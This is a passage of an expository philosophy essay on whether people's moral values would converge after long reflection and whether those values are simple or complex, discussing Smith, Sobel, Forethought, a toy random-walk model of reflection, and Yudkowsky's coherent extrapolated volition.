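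This selection can have a large effect. Suppose there are 1,000 moral questions, of which 950 split people 99 to 1 and 50 split them evenly. Two random people would agree on about 96 per cent of the questions. But if philosophers wrote about only the 50 difficult ones and we surveyed people on those, two random people would agree only half the time, and we might conclude that people hardly share any moral intuitions.

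We could as easily choose questions that make desires look divisive. In the Michigan survey, about one adult in five had no children and did not want any. If we treat everyone else as wanting children, two adults chosen at random would agree with probability 0.68, almost the same as for diverting the trolley. The offer of a job with more status but less time for family might well split people as evenly as the footbridge case does. Conversely, Curry and colleagues found almost no exceptions to judgements as simple as "it is good to return favours". People seem to agree in both their desires and their intuitions when the question is easy, and to disagree when they must give up one thing they value for another.

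Desires and intuitions also have no common scale. In surveys of desires, people usually rate how important something is, while in philosophical thought experiments they usually answer yes or no. Suppose one person rates the importance of friendship as 8 out of 10 and another rates it as 9. If a researcher converts these ratings to yes or no, the two people agree if the cutoff for "important" is 8 but disagree if it is 9.

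Standard deviations partly solve this problem by letting us measure the gap between groups against the variation within them. Men and women differ by about 0.7 standard deviations in sex drive, by 0.57 in their inclination to reject harm and by 0.10 in their inclination to choose the best outcome. On these few figures, the sexes differ no more in their moral inclinations than in one of their most basic drives. But we can't use standard deviations to find out whether people vary more in sex drive than in moral inclinations, because the spread of each is 1 standard deviation by definition.

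Researchers mostly learn about desires by asking people to describe themselves, but someone who craves status may not know it or may not want to say so. This could be one reason why power ranks last in surveys of values almost everywhere. If people in every country give the respectable answer, their desires will look more alike than they are. People may also want to look good when they answer thought experiments, such as the trolley problem in which they say whether they would push a man to his death. But no answer to that problem is as clearly the respectable one, so surveys of desires probably exaggerate agreement more than surveys of philosophical intuitions do.

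Questionnaires also fail to show the conflict between people with self-indexed desires, such as the two kings who both wanted Milan. In many thought experiments, everyone judges the same outcome, such as one stranger dying to save five, so any disagreement shows up in the results. A fair comparison would use questions about outcomes in both cases, and it might show that people differ more in their desires than in their intuitions.

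The strong claim that people's intuitions differ more than their basic desires therefore has little support. Nobody has measured both in the same people with comparable questions, and the best-known evidence for the claim comes mostly from questions that philosophers chose because they are hard. If Knobe's proposal applies to ethics, people could share intuitions about as widely as they share basic desires, and differ mainly in how strong their intuitions are.

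A weaker claim still holds. People's verdicts on contested moral questions, and the theories they build to justify them, vary more than what they tell psychologists they care about. These verdicts and theories vary even among people with the same culture and training. This may be the difference that matters most for the reflection-based view, because people who reason about ethics build on the judgements they decide to keep. Anna kept the judgement that distance is irrelevant and her brother gave it up, so from then on they reasoned from different premises, even if they had once seen the case of the two children in much the same way.

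## Whether reflection brings people's values together

Anna and her brother now reason from different premises, but neither has finished reflecting. He might find an argument that makes him give up the idea that distance matters, or she might decide she was wrong to drop it. Philosophers disagree about whether the two would end up with the same values if both reflected for long enough, knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes.

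If people's values would converge after enough reflection, their present disagreements are mostly a sign that they haven't thought enough, and a person can learn what they would value after reflection from anyone who has thought harder than they have. If their values wouldn't converge, reflection may leave people further apart than when they started.

### Smith's claim that rational people would agree

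The best-known case for convergence is in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith claimed that all fully rational people would have the same desires, and that if they wouldn't, nobody has a reason to do anything. According to Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), a fully rational person in Smith's sense has no false beliefs and every relevant true one, reasons correctly about means and ends, imagines her options vividly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and has desires that fit together.

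The description includes nothing about what a rational person wants. This makes the claim interesting, since anyone could guarantee agreement by counting only people who want the right things as rational.

The claim covers every possible reasoner, not just every human being. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that if everyone alive happened to want only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, they would agree only by luck, and if everyone happened to want something else, different things would be good. Smith wanted morality to apply to people whatever they start out wanting, so the agreement had to come from rationality itself.

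The kind of agreement Smith had in mind allows for self-indexed desires, which refer to the person who has them. Two fully rational kings who each wanted to rule Milan would therefore count as having converged, even though they could still fight over it. Smith also thinks that a parent has special reasons to look after her own child, although he describes ideal desires as the same for everybody. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, sees a tension between these claims and argues that resolving it requires rethinking convergence.

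Tastes are another apparent exception, but Smith treats them as part of a person's circumstances, like living near a particular bar. He prefers beer and a friend prefers wine, but they can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar.

Sobel accepts this for tastes but doubts that it works for ideals, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. For Smith's convergence to happen, rational people would have to agree on which of their preferences are ideals, and then share those ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even on days when they don't feel like it, while others regard fashion as a matter of taste. It is hard to think of a fact or a rule of logic that would settle which of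 them is right.

Sobel also rejects the claim that there would be no reasons without convergence. Anna surely has a reason to avoid pain, and she would still have it if a perfectly rational stranger wanted something different.

### Errors, arguments and moral truths

Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research organisation Forethought on how good the long-term future could be, gives the example of people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they disagree about what would happen if it were legal. Better evidence might end such a dispute. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. If most moral disagreements are of these two kinds, people who reflect well should agree much more than people do now.

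Smith thought moral argument can do more than correct such errors. He pointed out that it often ends in agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people are discovering moral truths that aren't obvious. He agreed with Derek Parfit's 1984 claim that belief in God had held back moral reasoning. On this view, non-religious ethics is a young subject, and we can't yet tell whether people will come to agree about it as they do about mathematics.

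If moral realism is correct and careful reasoners tend to find the moral truths, then reflection should also lead people who start with different opinions toward the same views. Realism alone would not be enough, because a moral truth that nobody could detect would not bring anyone together.

Smith has since given up his own argument. In his 2024 article, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, evidently modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises fairly, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon believes in duties that don't reduce to producing the best outcome. To show that one of them is not an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say which premises are credible. He can't define credible premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable,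 because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that there is such a truth. In 1994 he had tried to exclude people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't define these faults without assuming which conclusions are right.

Smith still thinks that all reflective agents have the same obligations, but he now argues for this from what an agent is. A parasite lives off its host, so we can rank parasites by how well they do that. Similarly, he thinks, we can rank agents by how well they do what agents do, and this ranking has moral consequences. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) arrives at two principles, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one. David Enoch objected to earlier arguments of this kind in 2006, saying that a person can ask why she should care about being a good agent. Similarly,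 a man who lives off his parents may be an excellent parasite, but that gives him no reason to continue. Smith can reply that the man can stop being a parasite, while nobody can stop being an agent and still ask what to do. Even if this reply works, people have to weigh the two principles against each other, and Singer and Scanlon might weigh them differently.

Philosophers might also just need more time to agree. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, tests this idea by imagining two communities of philosophers, each as large and long-lived as we like. In one, nearly everyone agrees about the main questions. They might all hold that morality is about producing pleasure, for example, and argue only about the details. In the other, no consensus lasts, because a new generation always overturns it. Helton thinks something has gone wrong in the first community, which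 reminds her of a religious group with a doctrine. She concludes that either agreement is a defect in philosophy or our present methods are too crude to produce any philosophical knowledge.

Her informal enquiries suggest that many philosophers, though not all, share her suspicion of the first community. The others still have to explain how present methods could bring an ideal community to agreement, which she finds extremely hard to imagine. She concentrates on questions about knowledge and what exists, so her conclusions might not hold for ethics. If our methods are as crude as she fears, disagreement among today's philosophers is weak evidence about what better methods would achieve.

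### What past moral change can show

Few people now defend slavery in public, though many once did. Opinions about democracy, civil rights and the position of women have also changed greatly in many countries. These changes are the best historical evidence for convergence, and Smith appealed to past disputes that had seemed impossible to resolve but ended partly through argument.

Sobel objects that past moral agreement often had causes besides good argument. Many historical arguments rested on false beliefs, or persuaded people for reasons other than their merits. Others faced little opposition because the people who would have objected were in no position to do so. People who came to agree usually already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary. Religious authority also helped produce much past agreement, so anyone who expects religion to decline, as Smith did, can't assume that the same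 process will continue. To support a claim about all rational beings, Smith would need several cases in which good arguments led very different cultures to agree.

Forethought adds that people today hold modern values partly because of the events that made those values common, so it is unsurprising that they think history has moved in the right direction. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be more authoritarian. Alternatively, liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they might become less common when economies change.

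The changes don't all look like progress from a single moral point of view either. A utilitarian may welcome the end of legal slavery but be appalled that factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now kill tens of billions of animals a year. Whatever produced the earlier changes may not work for chickens or people not yet born, because they can't protest and organise on their own behalf as enslaved people and women could.

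"Worldwide divergence of values" (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) used surveys from 76 countries to show that national values grew further apart on average between 1981 and 2022. The gap widened most over tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest, though neighbouring countries became more alike. These results undermine the idea that everyone's values are already converging. But they are weak evidence about what ideal reflection would do, since most respondents had presumably not spent years on moral philosophy.

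### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Forethought gives several reasons not to expect this agreement to survive long reflection.

Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them without sharing any final values. For example, a hedonist and a preference-satisfaction theorist, who thinks a life goes well if the person gets what she wants, both want to cure a child's malaria. The disease makes the child miserable and prevents her from doing most of what she wants to do.

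The two theories lead to different choices once people have dealt with such obvious problems and can shape a life more precisely. The hedonist would keep making the life more pleasant, perhaps until the person was in constant bliss and hardly wanted anything in particular. The defender of preferences would give the person ambitious projects and the means to complete them, even if she often felt tired or anxious. The further each went, the worse the other would find the result. They agreed about malaria because getting rid of it both makes life more pleasant and satisfies people's preferences.

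People also have strong reasons to conform, so agreement can spread without anyone having found a better argument. Someone who openly holds strange moral views may lose friends and find it harder to trade or work with others, and what people say in public tends to influence what they believe. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

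Finally, most people have done very little moral reflection, so any similarity between their views now may not last. Two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought therefore describes reflection as an at least partly random walk through the space of possible views, which on average takes people further from one another the longer they continue.

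This picture alone doesn't show that people will diverge. If good arguments steadily lead everyone towards the same views, two people whose views also change at random may still end up close together. We need to know how people's views could separate, and whether anything would bring them back together.

### How two careful people can end up apart

People can start with different intuitions, or with the same intuitions in different strengths, as Anna and her brother may have done.

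People who start with exactly the same intuitions might diverge if they meet moral theories in a different order, because people take the shortcut of treating exceptions to a good pattern as mistakes. Suppose that two sisters give the same yes-or-no answers to twenty moral questions, and that each will adopt the first theory that fits at least fifteen of her answers. One theory fits answers 1 to 16 and another fits answers 5 to 20. The elder sister reads about the first theory and changes her answers to questions 17 to 20 to match it. The second theory now fits only twelve of her answers, so she rejects it when she reads about it later. The younger sister reads about the second theory first and changes her answers to questions 1 to 4 to match it. The sisters now disagree about eight of the twenty questions, although each has considered both theories.

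Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which people consider moral cases affects even experts' judgements. In an online experiment, 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia judged pairs of cases like the trolley and the footbridge, in an order that varied from person to person. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to be harsher about diverting the trolley, presumably because they want to be consistent. The order influenced the philosophers about as much as the other two groups, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

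In a second study, published in 2015, the same researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who said they were experts on the issue were no less susceptible. But a questionnaire takes only minutes, while a philosopher who spends ten years on the footbridge case will meet it in many contexts. The experiments show that expertise does not remove the influence of order over short periods, but they do not show that the influence lasts or grows.

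People might also correct for it. If the elder sister learned that she would have adopted the other theory had she read a different book first, she might restore her original twenty answers and start again. Someone who always did this would keep only the conclusions she could reach by many routes. But people would do this only if they cared about this kind of stability, and a convinced utilitarian might just be glad that she read the right book first.

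### A simple model of reflection

A model with one dimension shows what the disagreement about convergence is about. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of its numbers. Let a person's position x on a line stand for some feature of her values, such as how much weight she gives to strangers. Each time she reflects, she moves by a random step with an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

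new x = x + step.

On one view, no moral truth or shared human nature guides reflection, so where people end up depends on the accidents of their route. In a simple model of this view, two people start at the same point and take independent random steps, each with a variance of 1. After n steps, each person's position has a variance of n, so the gap between them has a variance of 2n. Their typical (root-mean-square) distance is therefore √(2n), or about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

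Now suppose that both people are drawn towards the same point a, and keep only 0.9 of their distance from it at each step:

new x = a + 0.9(x − a) + step.

Each person's variance v now settles at about 5.3, the solution of v = 0.81v + 1. The gap between two people has twice this variance, so the typical distance settles near 3.2 however long they continue. Where they began also stops mattering. The effect of starting 20 apart practically disappears within 100 steps, whereas without the attractor it would never fade. Smith needed this result, and a moral realist who thinks that people can detect moral truths can accept the same picture. So can someone who rejects realism but thinks that human nature leads all careful people to similar conclusions. But because the gap doesn't shrink to zero, Smith's claim of full agreement would also require the random steps to shrink to zero as people approach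 the ideal.

In the third case, each person has her own attractor. If the attractors are 20 apart, the typical distance between people's values settles at about 20.3, and further reflection does not reduce it. Street's view allows this outcome, since Anna and a reflective lion could each settle reliably, but on different values.

People can't easily tell from the early steps of reflection whether they share an attractor. After two steps, two people who started together are typically 2.0 apart without an attractor and 1.9 apart with a shared one. If humanity has only begun to reflect, today's level of agreement fits either case.

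Agreement among people who talk to each other is also hard to interpret. If two people read the same books and discuss them, their steps will be similar. With a correlation of 0.9 between their steps and no attractor, they would typically be only about 4.5 units apart after 100 steps. They might take their agreement as evidence that they had found something, when it came only from the similarity of their steps. This is one reason Sobel insists on evidence from cultures that started far apart.

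### Who decides what counts as reflecting well

In the model, everyone reflects in the same way, but real people also disagree about how to reflect. One person will accept a strange conclusion for the sake of a simple theory, while another treats the strangeness as proof that the theory is wrong. People also differ in how much inconsistency they can tolerate and how far they will move from their current values. Some will question everything except their religion or their concern for their own country.

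If one procedure were clearly correct, these differences would just be further mistakes. Philosophers have tried to identify such a procedure, and the obvious proposal is to give each person all the facts. This works well for Williams's man with the bottle of petrol. But Anna and her brother already knew the facts about the two children, and no further fact settled which opinion to drop. Sobel's doubt about ideal advisers also applies here, since a person who knew everything might be too different from their original self to judge what that self really wants.

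Information can also change people in ways that are hard to classify. Imagine a novel that contains no false statements or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists. Anna, who hasn't read it, would say it brainwashes people, but if she read it, she would say it had opened her eyes. When an orator persuades someone that two and two make five, we can check his claim against arithmetic. But if there are no independent truths about value, we have nothing similar to check the novel against.

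Perhaps each person should reflect in the way she prefers. This seems respectful, and Oesterheld suggested something similar for other people's preferences. But Anna may be as unsure about how to reflect as she is about what to value. She could also favour the wrong method, for example one that would lead her to stop caring about her children. She would probably take that as a reason to distrust the method. It is not obvious why her opinions about methods should overrule her love for her children, when both are just attitudes she has.

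A person can't decide which method of reflection to use by asking which one she would choose if she were more reflective. That is circular, because she would first need to know which kind of reflection to use in answering the question. Requiring that she approve of the method after using it doesn't help either, since someone who had been successfully brainwashed would approve of brainwashing.

If no procedure has special authority, there may be no single set of values that Anna would have on reflection. Her values could differ between procedures as well as from her brother's. Defenders of idealised values can reply that many useful ideas are vague. No exact number of hairs makes a man bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, nearly every plausible procedure would lead Anna to stop funding a charity that wastes her money, and hardly any would lead her to devote her life to eating bricks.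 Idealisation can then rule out many mistakes and still leave several sets of values open to her.

In that case she has to choose which of her possible selves to listen to, and that choice partly creates her values instead of revealing them. The surer she already is of what she cares about, the more she risks losing by deferring to a version of herself she doesn't understand.

### Forethought's argument against expecting convergence

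Forethought asks whether most people with power would come to share an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. This is a demanding test, because people could share a false view, or share a true one and ignore it. Forethought first considers what would happen if moral realism is true, and then if it is false.

If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But Forethought thinks the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange, so they might not want to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief always gives people some motivation to act on it. If it does, people who suspect the truth will be inconvenient may prefer not to find out, like someone who avoids a lecture about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth without changing how they act.

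Someone choosing a birthday present for her husband might suspect that after centuries of reflection she would no longer think his interests deserve special treatment. Most people in her position would still buy the present, because they want to do particular good things, such as pleasing a husband or feeding the hungry, more than they want to do whatever turns out to be best.

The claim that the true morality would seem strange is the weakest part of this half of the argument. A realist who believes our strongest intuitions are mostly accurate would expect the truth to look fairly familiar. However, even Singer's principle, which people can understand using familiar concepts, would require most people to give much more than they do.

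If moral realism is false, there is no independent moral truth for people's values to converge on. The simplest alternative is that one outcome is better than another from a person's perspective if she prefers it. People prefer different outcomes, partly because many of their desires are self-indexed (about themselves in particular). A more careful version appeals to what each person would prefer after idealisation. But someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has little reason to believe that one way of idealising is objectively correct. If each person reflects in her own way, from her own starting point, Forethought sees no reason why everyone should reach the same answer to every question.

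The essay uses the example of two people who have both become classical utilitarians to show how many questions there are. They agree that only pleasure and suffering matter and that everyone's count equally. But they still have to decide exactly what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or machine could produce those experiences. Many possible experiences are ones no human has ever had. Humans' shared preferences were never shaped by such choices, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those preferences led both people to the same answers. People who also value knowledge, beauty or fairness would have to agree on how to weigh these against each other.

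This half of the argument is convincing about exact agreement but has less bearing on rough agreement. The two utilitarians would support the same hospitals and oppose the same wars, and for most purposes we would say they share values. Forethought considers their remaining difference serious because it assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small differences in values can make the future much worse. How much small differences matter depends on how value grows with the resources people have. Someone who rejects the assumption can accept nearly all the rest of the argument and still expect reflection to bring people closer together in the ways that affect their lives.

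### Individual, human or wider convergence

Reflection could have three outcomes. People might each end up with different values, even if they seem to agree today. Humans might converge with one another but not with other kinds of intelligent beings. Or humans might also converge with many other kinds of beings, including some whose evolutionary history is nothing like ours.

Forethought considers human-wide convergence, the middle position, less plausible than the other two. If shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details, something else has to bring people to the same answer. For example, the arguments for one moral view might be much stronger than those for any other, or anyone who had a wonderful experience might be able to tell that it was good. Either would influence an intelligent alien as well as a human. Human-wide convergence also requires an explanation of why reflection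 would unite all humans but not extend to other intelligent beings.

The special explanation may exist, though. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, humans share complex emotional machinery that an alien would lack. Reflection might lead people to agree wherever that machinery gives strong and similar responses, as it does to the suffering of a child, and leave other questions unsettled. Humans could then agree much more with each other than with aliens, though this would fall short of the exact agreement that Forethought asks about.

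Reflection might also bring people to agree on some values but not others. If the members of one society ultimately cared only about building dams, and those of another only about composing music, both societies would probably develop rules against theft and fraud, because people who can't trust each other would struggle to do either. These similar rules wouldn't mean that the societies would eventually agree about everything, since discussing theft would not make the musicians care about dams for their own sake. Some of the moral agreement that Curry and colleagues found in 60 societies may be of this kind, since all seven of the judgements they looked for concern cooperation.

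Whether reflection brings people's values together matters for at least one practical proposal, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), which is the source of his formula for idealised values. Under this proposal, a powerful AI would act on the wishes that people share after idealisation, and hold back where their wishes conflict. If people's values would converge after reflection, the proposal would give the AI a good deal of guidance. If not, it might give very little, or its results might depend on how the designers combined people's wishes.

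In *CEV*, Tomasik expects the second problem. The designers would have to decide whose wishes count, and he asks why they should include all living humans but no animals. They could also extrapolate those wishes in an enormous number of ways, and small differences in method might change the result completely. He doesn't think better information would remove every conflict, because some non-religious people who have thought about abortion for equally long still disagree about whether it is wrong. Tomasik later became more sympathetic to the spirit of the proposal, as a way for people with different values to compromise, but he remained uneasy about what it might conclude.

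## Whether the resulting values are simple or complex

Even if Anna and her brother never agree, each of them might end up with values simple enough to state in a sentence or complex enough to fill a book. Anna, for example, could go on caring about strangers, her own children, honesty, music and the new kitchen, with no single concern behind them all. According to the complexity thesis, no single rule or short list of rules captures what humans care about.

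### How to measure complexity

Mathematicians measure the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, which they call its Kolmogorov complexity. If someone rolls a ten-sided die a million times, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can print it. The first million digits of pi also look random, but a program of a few lines can print them. People's wants could similarly look like a jumble and still follow from a simple rule.

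In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky applies this measure to the goals of an AI. He thinks an AI that had to do the right thing without learning anything more from humans would need goals containing a large amount of data. Arbital's *Complexity of value* contrasts values with knowledge. Natural selection favoured ancestors who got practical questions right, and their descendants can also understand general relativity, because the same basic way of weighing evidence works for both. According to the complexity thesis, what is worth wanting has no similar core.

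The most obvious evidence for the thesis is the number of things that people seem to want for their own sake. In his textbook *Ethics*, the philosopher William Frankena gave a long, open-ended list of them: life, health and strength; pleasure, happiness and contentment; knowledge and wisdom; beauty and the experience of it; virtue; love and friendship; fairness in who gets what; power and achievement; freedom and self-expression; peace and security; adventure and novelty; and a good reputation.

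Some of these values may only be means to others. A hedonist would say that people want knowledge and friendship because they are pleasant. But many people would rather find out that a friend has been lying to them than stay happy in ignorance.

Frankena's list is fairly short. Suppose it has thirty items and a person gives each a weight from 1 to 100. Picking one weight takes about 6.6 yes-or-no answers, since each answer halves the possibilities, so about 200 answers would fix all thirty weights. Most of the complexity must therefore lie in what the items mean. Anyone who has had friends knows what "friendship" means, but a reader with no human experience would have to learn that friends may tease each other, and that someone who flatters you all day is not a good friend.

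"Make everyone happy" may also sound simpler than it is, because everyone who hears it already knows what happiness feels like. Endress (2022, *In defense of epicycles*) questions whether formal simplicity is a good guide to what people find easy to learn. He argues that ease of learning depends on the concepts and abilities people already have.

### From many motives to complex values

Natural selection left people with many separate motives, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why the values that grew out of them should reduce to a single one.

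This may be a good explanation of why people want many things. But if a person's actual values are the ones she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, most of her evolved motives might be mere behaviour, which she would give up after enough thought.

Anna's friend Ruth, a utilitarian, thinks this is true of her. She gets bored, enjoys admiration and loves her sister, but she says that only everyone's happiness matters in the end and that her other motives are leftovers from evolution. If evolved motives guaranteed complex values, Ruth would be factually wrong about her own values. Without that guarantee, her critics might only be able to say that her plans would be bad by the critics' own standards.

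Ruth's case shows that people who believe the complexity thesis need a reason to expect that values will still be complex after reflection. It doesn't show that anyone's values are simple, because Ruth may change her mind or have misjudged what she cares about.

### Whether simple values are improbable

One possible reason is that simplicity is rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter than those strings, and each program prints only one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be printed by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string itself.

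A brain holds an enormous amount of information, and nobody designed it around a single goal. If we know nothing else about a person's values, expecting them to reduce to one short rule is a little like expecting all the air in a room to gather in one corner. On this view, we should assume that a person's values are complex unless someone gives strong evidence that they are simple.

Ruth can reply that much of what a brain contains has nothing to do with values. A person with Tourette's syndrome may swear without wanting to, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others. A full description of their brains would include these facts, but a description of their values could leave them out. Similarly, a pocket calculator has intricate circuits, but we can say in a few words what it computes.

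The comparison is imperfect, because the calculator had a designer who wanted it to do arithmetic. Nothing similar gave the human brain a single overriding goal, so people are unlikely to start out with simple values. But Ruth reached her simple values later, by treating exceptions to a good pattern as mistakes, a shortcut that favours short principles. The counting argument assumes that nothing pushes the result towards simplicity, so it is weak when applied to someone who reflects as Ruth does.

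She could still be wrong about where her reflection will end. Until she knows, she has to take account of all the values she might turn out to have, and her uncertainty would be complicated to describe even if the final answer is short, which gives her a reason to be careful. Whether the answer is likely to be short still matters to her, because she would have a better chance of finding a short answer and writing it down.

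### Values that resist their own removal

Suppose someone offers Anna a pill that would end her love for her children but make her calmer and more generous to strangers. She thinks it over, sees that the children would be worse off, and refuses. Her decision rests partly on the love that the pill would remove. Sympathy for other people and the wish not to have an outsider redesign one's life work in much the same way. If many values lead people to reject changes that would remove them, much of the complexity of those values should survive reflection.

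Someone who craves chocolate wants to eat it but needn't want to keep craving it, so she might gladly take a pill that stopped the craving. Gibbard would call the craving a taste and Anna's love an ideal.

Boredom is harder to classify. Many people would be horrified by a future in which everyone relives the same perfect afternoon and never tires of it. Ruth feels this too, but she often wishes she got bored less easily, so she asks herself what is wrong with the afternoon. It seems trivial to her because nothing in it is difficult. When she asks why difficulty should matter, the only reason she can find is that she likes to be seen as someone who enjoys a challenge, and she doesn't want to base her values on that. Another person might find that he cares about variety itself, whether or not anyone is bored, and would refuse a pill against boredom as firmly as Anna refused hers.

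Ruth also objects that a belief, like a value, can lead a person to resist changing it. A man who thinks that all doctors lie will dismiss any doctor who tells him otherwise, but this gives him no good reason to keep his belief. The comparison is most convincing if there are independent moral truths that could make a value mistaken. If there are none, it is unclear what mistake Anna would make by keeping her love for her children.

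People with simple values would resist changing them just as much as people with complex values would. Ruth would refuse a pill that made her care about something besides happiness, because people would then be less happy. But nearly everyone starts with many values, so this resistance is some evidence that many people would keep them. The outcome may also depend on what a person changes first. Someone who first guarded against simplifying her values would probably keep most of them, while someone who first weakened her resistance to simplifying them might end up like Ruth.

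People also reject many motives only because those motives get in the way of something else. A novelist may wish she spent less time reading silly websites, but be happy to read them once she has finished her day's writing. She sees some value in the websites but thinks her novel matters more. She might even decide on reflection that she has been too puritanical and should have more fun. If most conflicts are like this, reflection will mainly rank people's values and discard fewer of them than Ruth expects.

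### What utilitarianism leaves open

Ruth's own principle is less simple than it sounds. Like Forethought's two utilitarians, she has to decide what pleasure is and what can feel it, and she has to choose between total and average happiness. To apply her principle to every possible case, she also has to answer questions such as these:

- If a simple machine stores its "pleasure" as a number, does making the number ten times larger make the machine's state ten times more valuable?
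- How should she count minds? If two computers run exactly the same happy mind, there may be one happy mind or two.
- What should she do if the world contains infinitely many people?

Comparing total welfare can fail even in easy cases if there are infinitely many generations. Suppose they could all have a welfare of 1, or the first generation could have 0 and all the others 1. It is clearly better if no generation has 0, but the total is infinite either way.

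*Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* describes a more general difficulty, which is that no method of scoring futures with ordinary numbers can meet two requirements that both seem reasonable. The first is that a future is better if it makes some generation better off and none worse off. The second is that swapping the welfare of a finite number of generations makes no difference.

Small doubts about such questions add up. If Ruth faces ten of them and has an independent 90 per cent chance of answering each correctly, her chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Utilitarians have also worked for decades without producing a theory precise enough to settle every case. Ruth can reply that few of them tried until recently, and that science may help to identify pleasure and pain. She may also have no intuition about some questions because she doesn't care how they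 are answered, and she could then choose any answer.

The argument shows that even apparently simple values are hard to state exactly, but not that Ruth's values are as complex as Anna's. Ten open questions with four possible answers each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions of utilitarianism, yet 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one. The description becomes long only if some of the answers are themselves long, as a full account of what counts as pleasure in any possible brain might be. The argument also does not show that a person with many evolved motives must have values much more complex than a pleasure-maximiser's.

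### Either source can give either result

It may seem natural to expect complex values from desires and simple ones from reasoning. But either source could produce either kind:

| Source of values | Simple result | Complex result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic desires | Hedonism, if people ultimately want only pleasure and relief from pain | Many separate ends, like those on Frankena's list |
| Moral reasoning | Utilitarianism, or Kant's categorical imperative | Ross's several duties, or Dancy's particularism |

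Jeremy Bentham thought that pleasure and pain govern everything people do. The simple learning formula fits this idea fairly well, since it uses a single number for reward. But a reward can teach someone to want a thing for its own sake, as may have happened with Tom and his woodwork.

In 1974 Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. He thought most would refuse because they want to do things, not just to experience doing them. But they might also refuse because they dislike change. Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and in some versions of the story about half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, but it does not show that people want only pleasure, since many chose to leave.

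Moral reasoning doesn't always lead to a single principle. Heathwood's *Monism and Pluralism about Value* contrasts Mill and Kant, who each based morality on one principle, with W. D. Ross, who listed several basic duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross included duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return kindnesses, distribute happiness fairly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. None always comes first, so when they conflict, a person has to judge which matters most in that situation.

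Ross reached this view by reflecting on cases. Suppose that keeping a promise to one man would do him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do someone else 1,001. If there are no other effects, a utilitarian has to break it. Ross thought it was obvious that such a small gain could not justify breaking the promise.

Heathwood points out that theories about what people ought to do differ from theories about what is good, and someone could accept several duties but only one kind of good. Ross, however, thought that virtue, knowledge and pleasure were each good in themselves, and that it was also good for people to be happy in proportion to their virtue.

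Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, goes further than Ross. He thinks moral thought doesn't depend on a suitable set of principles, because a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but if I then discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I may have no reason at all to do so.

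One could respond with a longer principle, such as that people should return what they borrow to whoever has a right to it, but Dancy would expect further exceptions. In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that if right acts had no pattern in common, nobody could learn from examples how to apply the word "right" to new cases. If they are correct, there is a pattern for people to learn, but it could be far too complicated for anyone to write down, as the pattern that lets us recognise a friend's face seems to be.

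A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that complex values fit naturally with rejecting moral realism, and simple values with accepting it. If values depend on what humans are like, they can be as complicated as humans are, whereas people often expect truths that don't depend on humans to be simple. These pairings aren't necessary, since Ross was a realist who believed in several basic duties.

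### Whether there is a reason to prefer simple principles

Most philosophers prefer the simpler of two theories if they are otherwise equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, having few and concise basic principles, from parsimony, assuming few kinds of things. Ruth's theory is more elegant than Ross's.

Some philosophers justify the preference for simplicity with results from statistics. A curve that passes through every measurement often predicts the next one badly, because it follows the errors as well as the real pattern. A moral realist can likewise treat intuitions as measurements of moral truths and ignore a few that don't fit a simple theory.

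The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone who rejects moral realism should give up some of their intuitions to fit a simple principle. If there are no moral facts for intuitions to measure, a simple principle isn't a better guide to the truth than a complicated one. A person could judge each case as it comes and keep all her intuitions.

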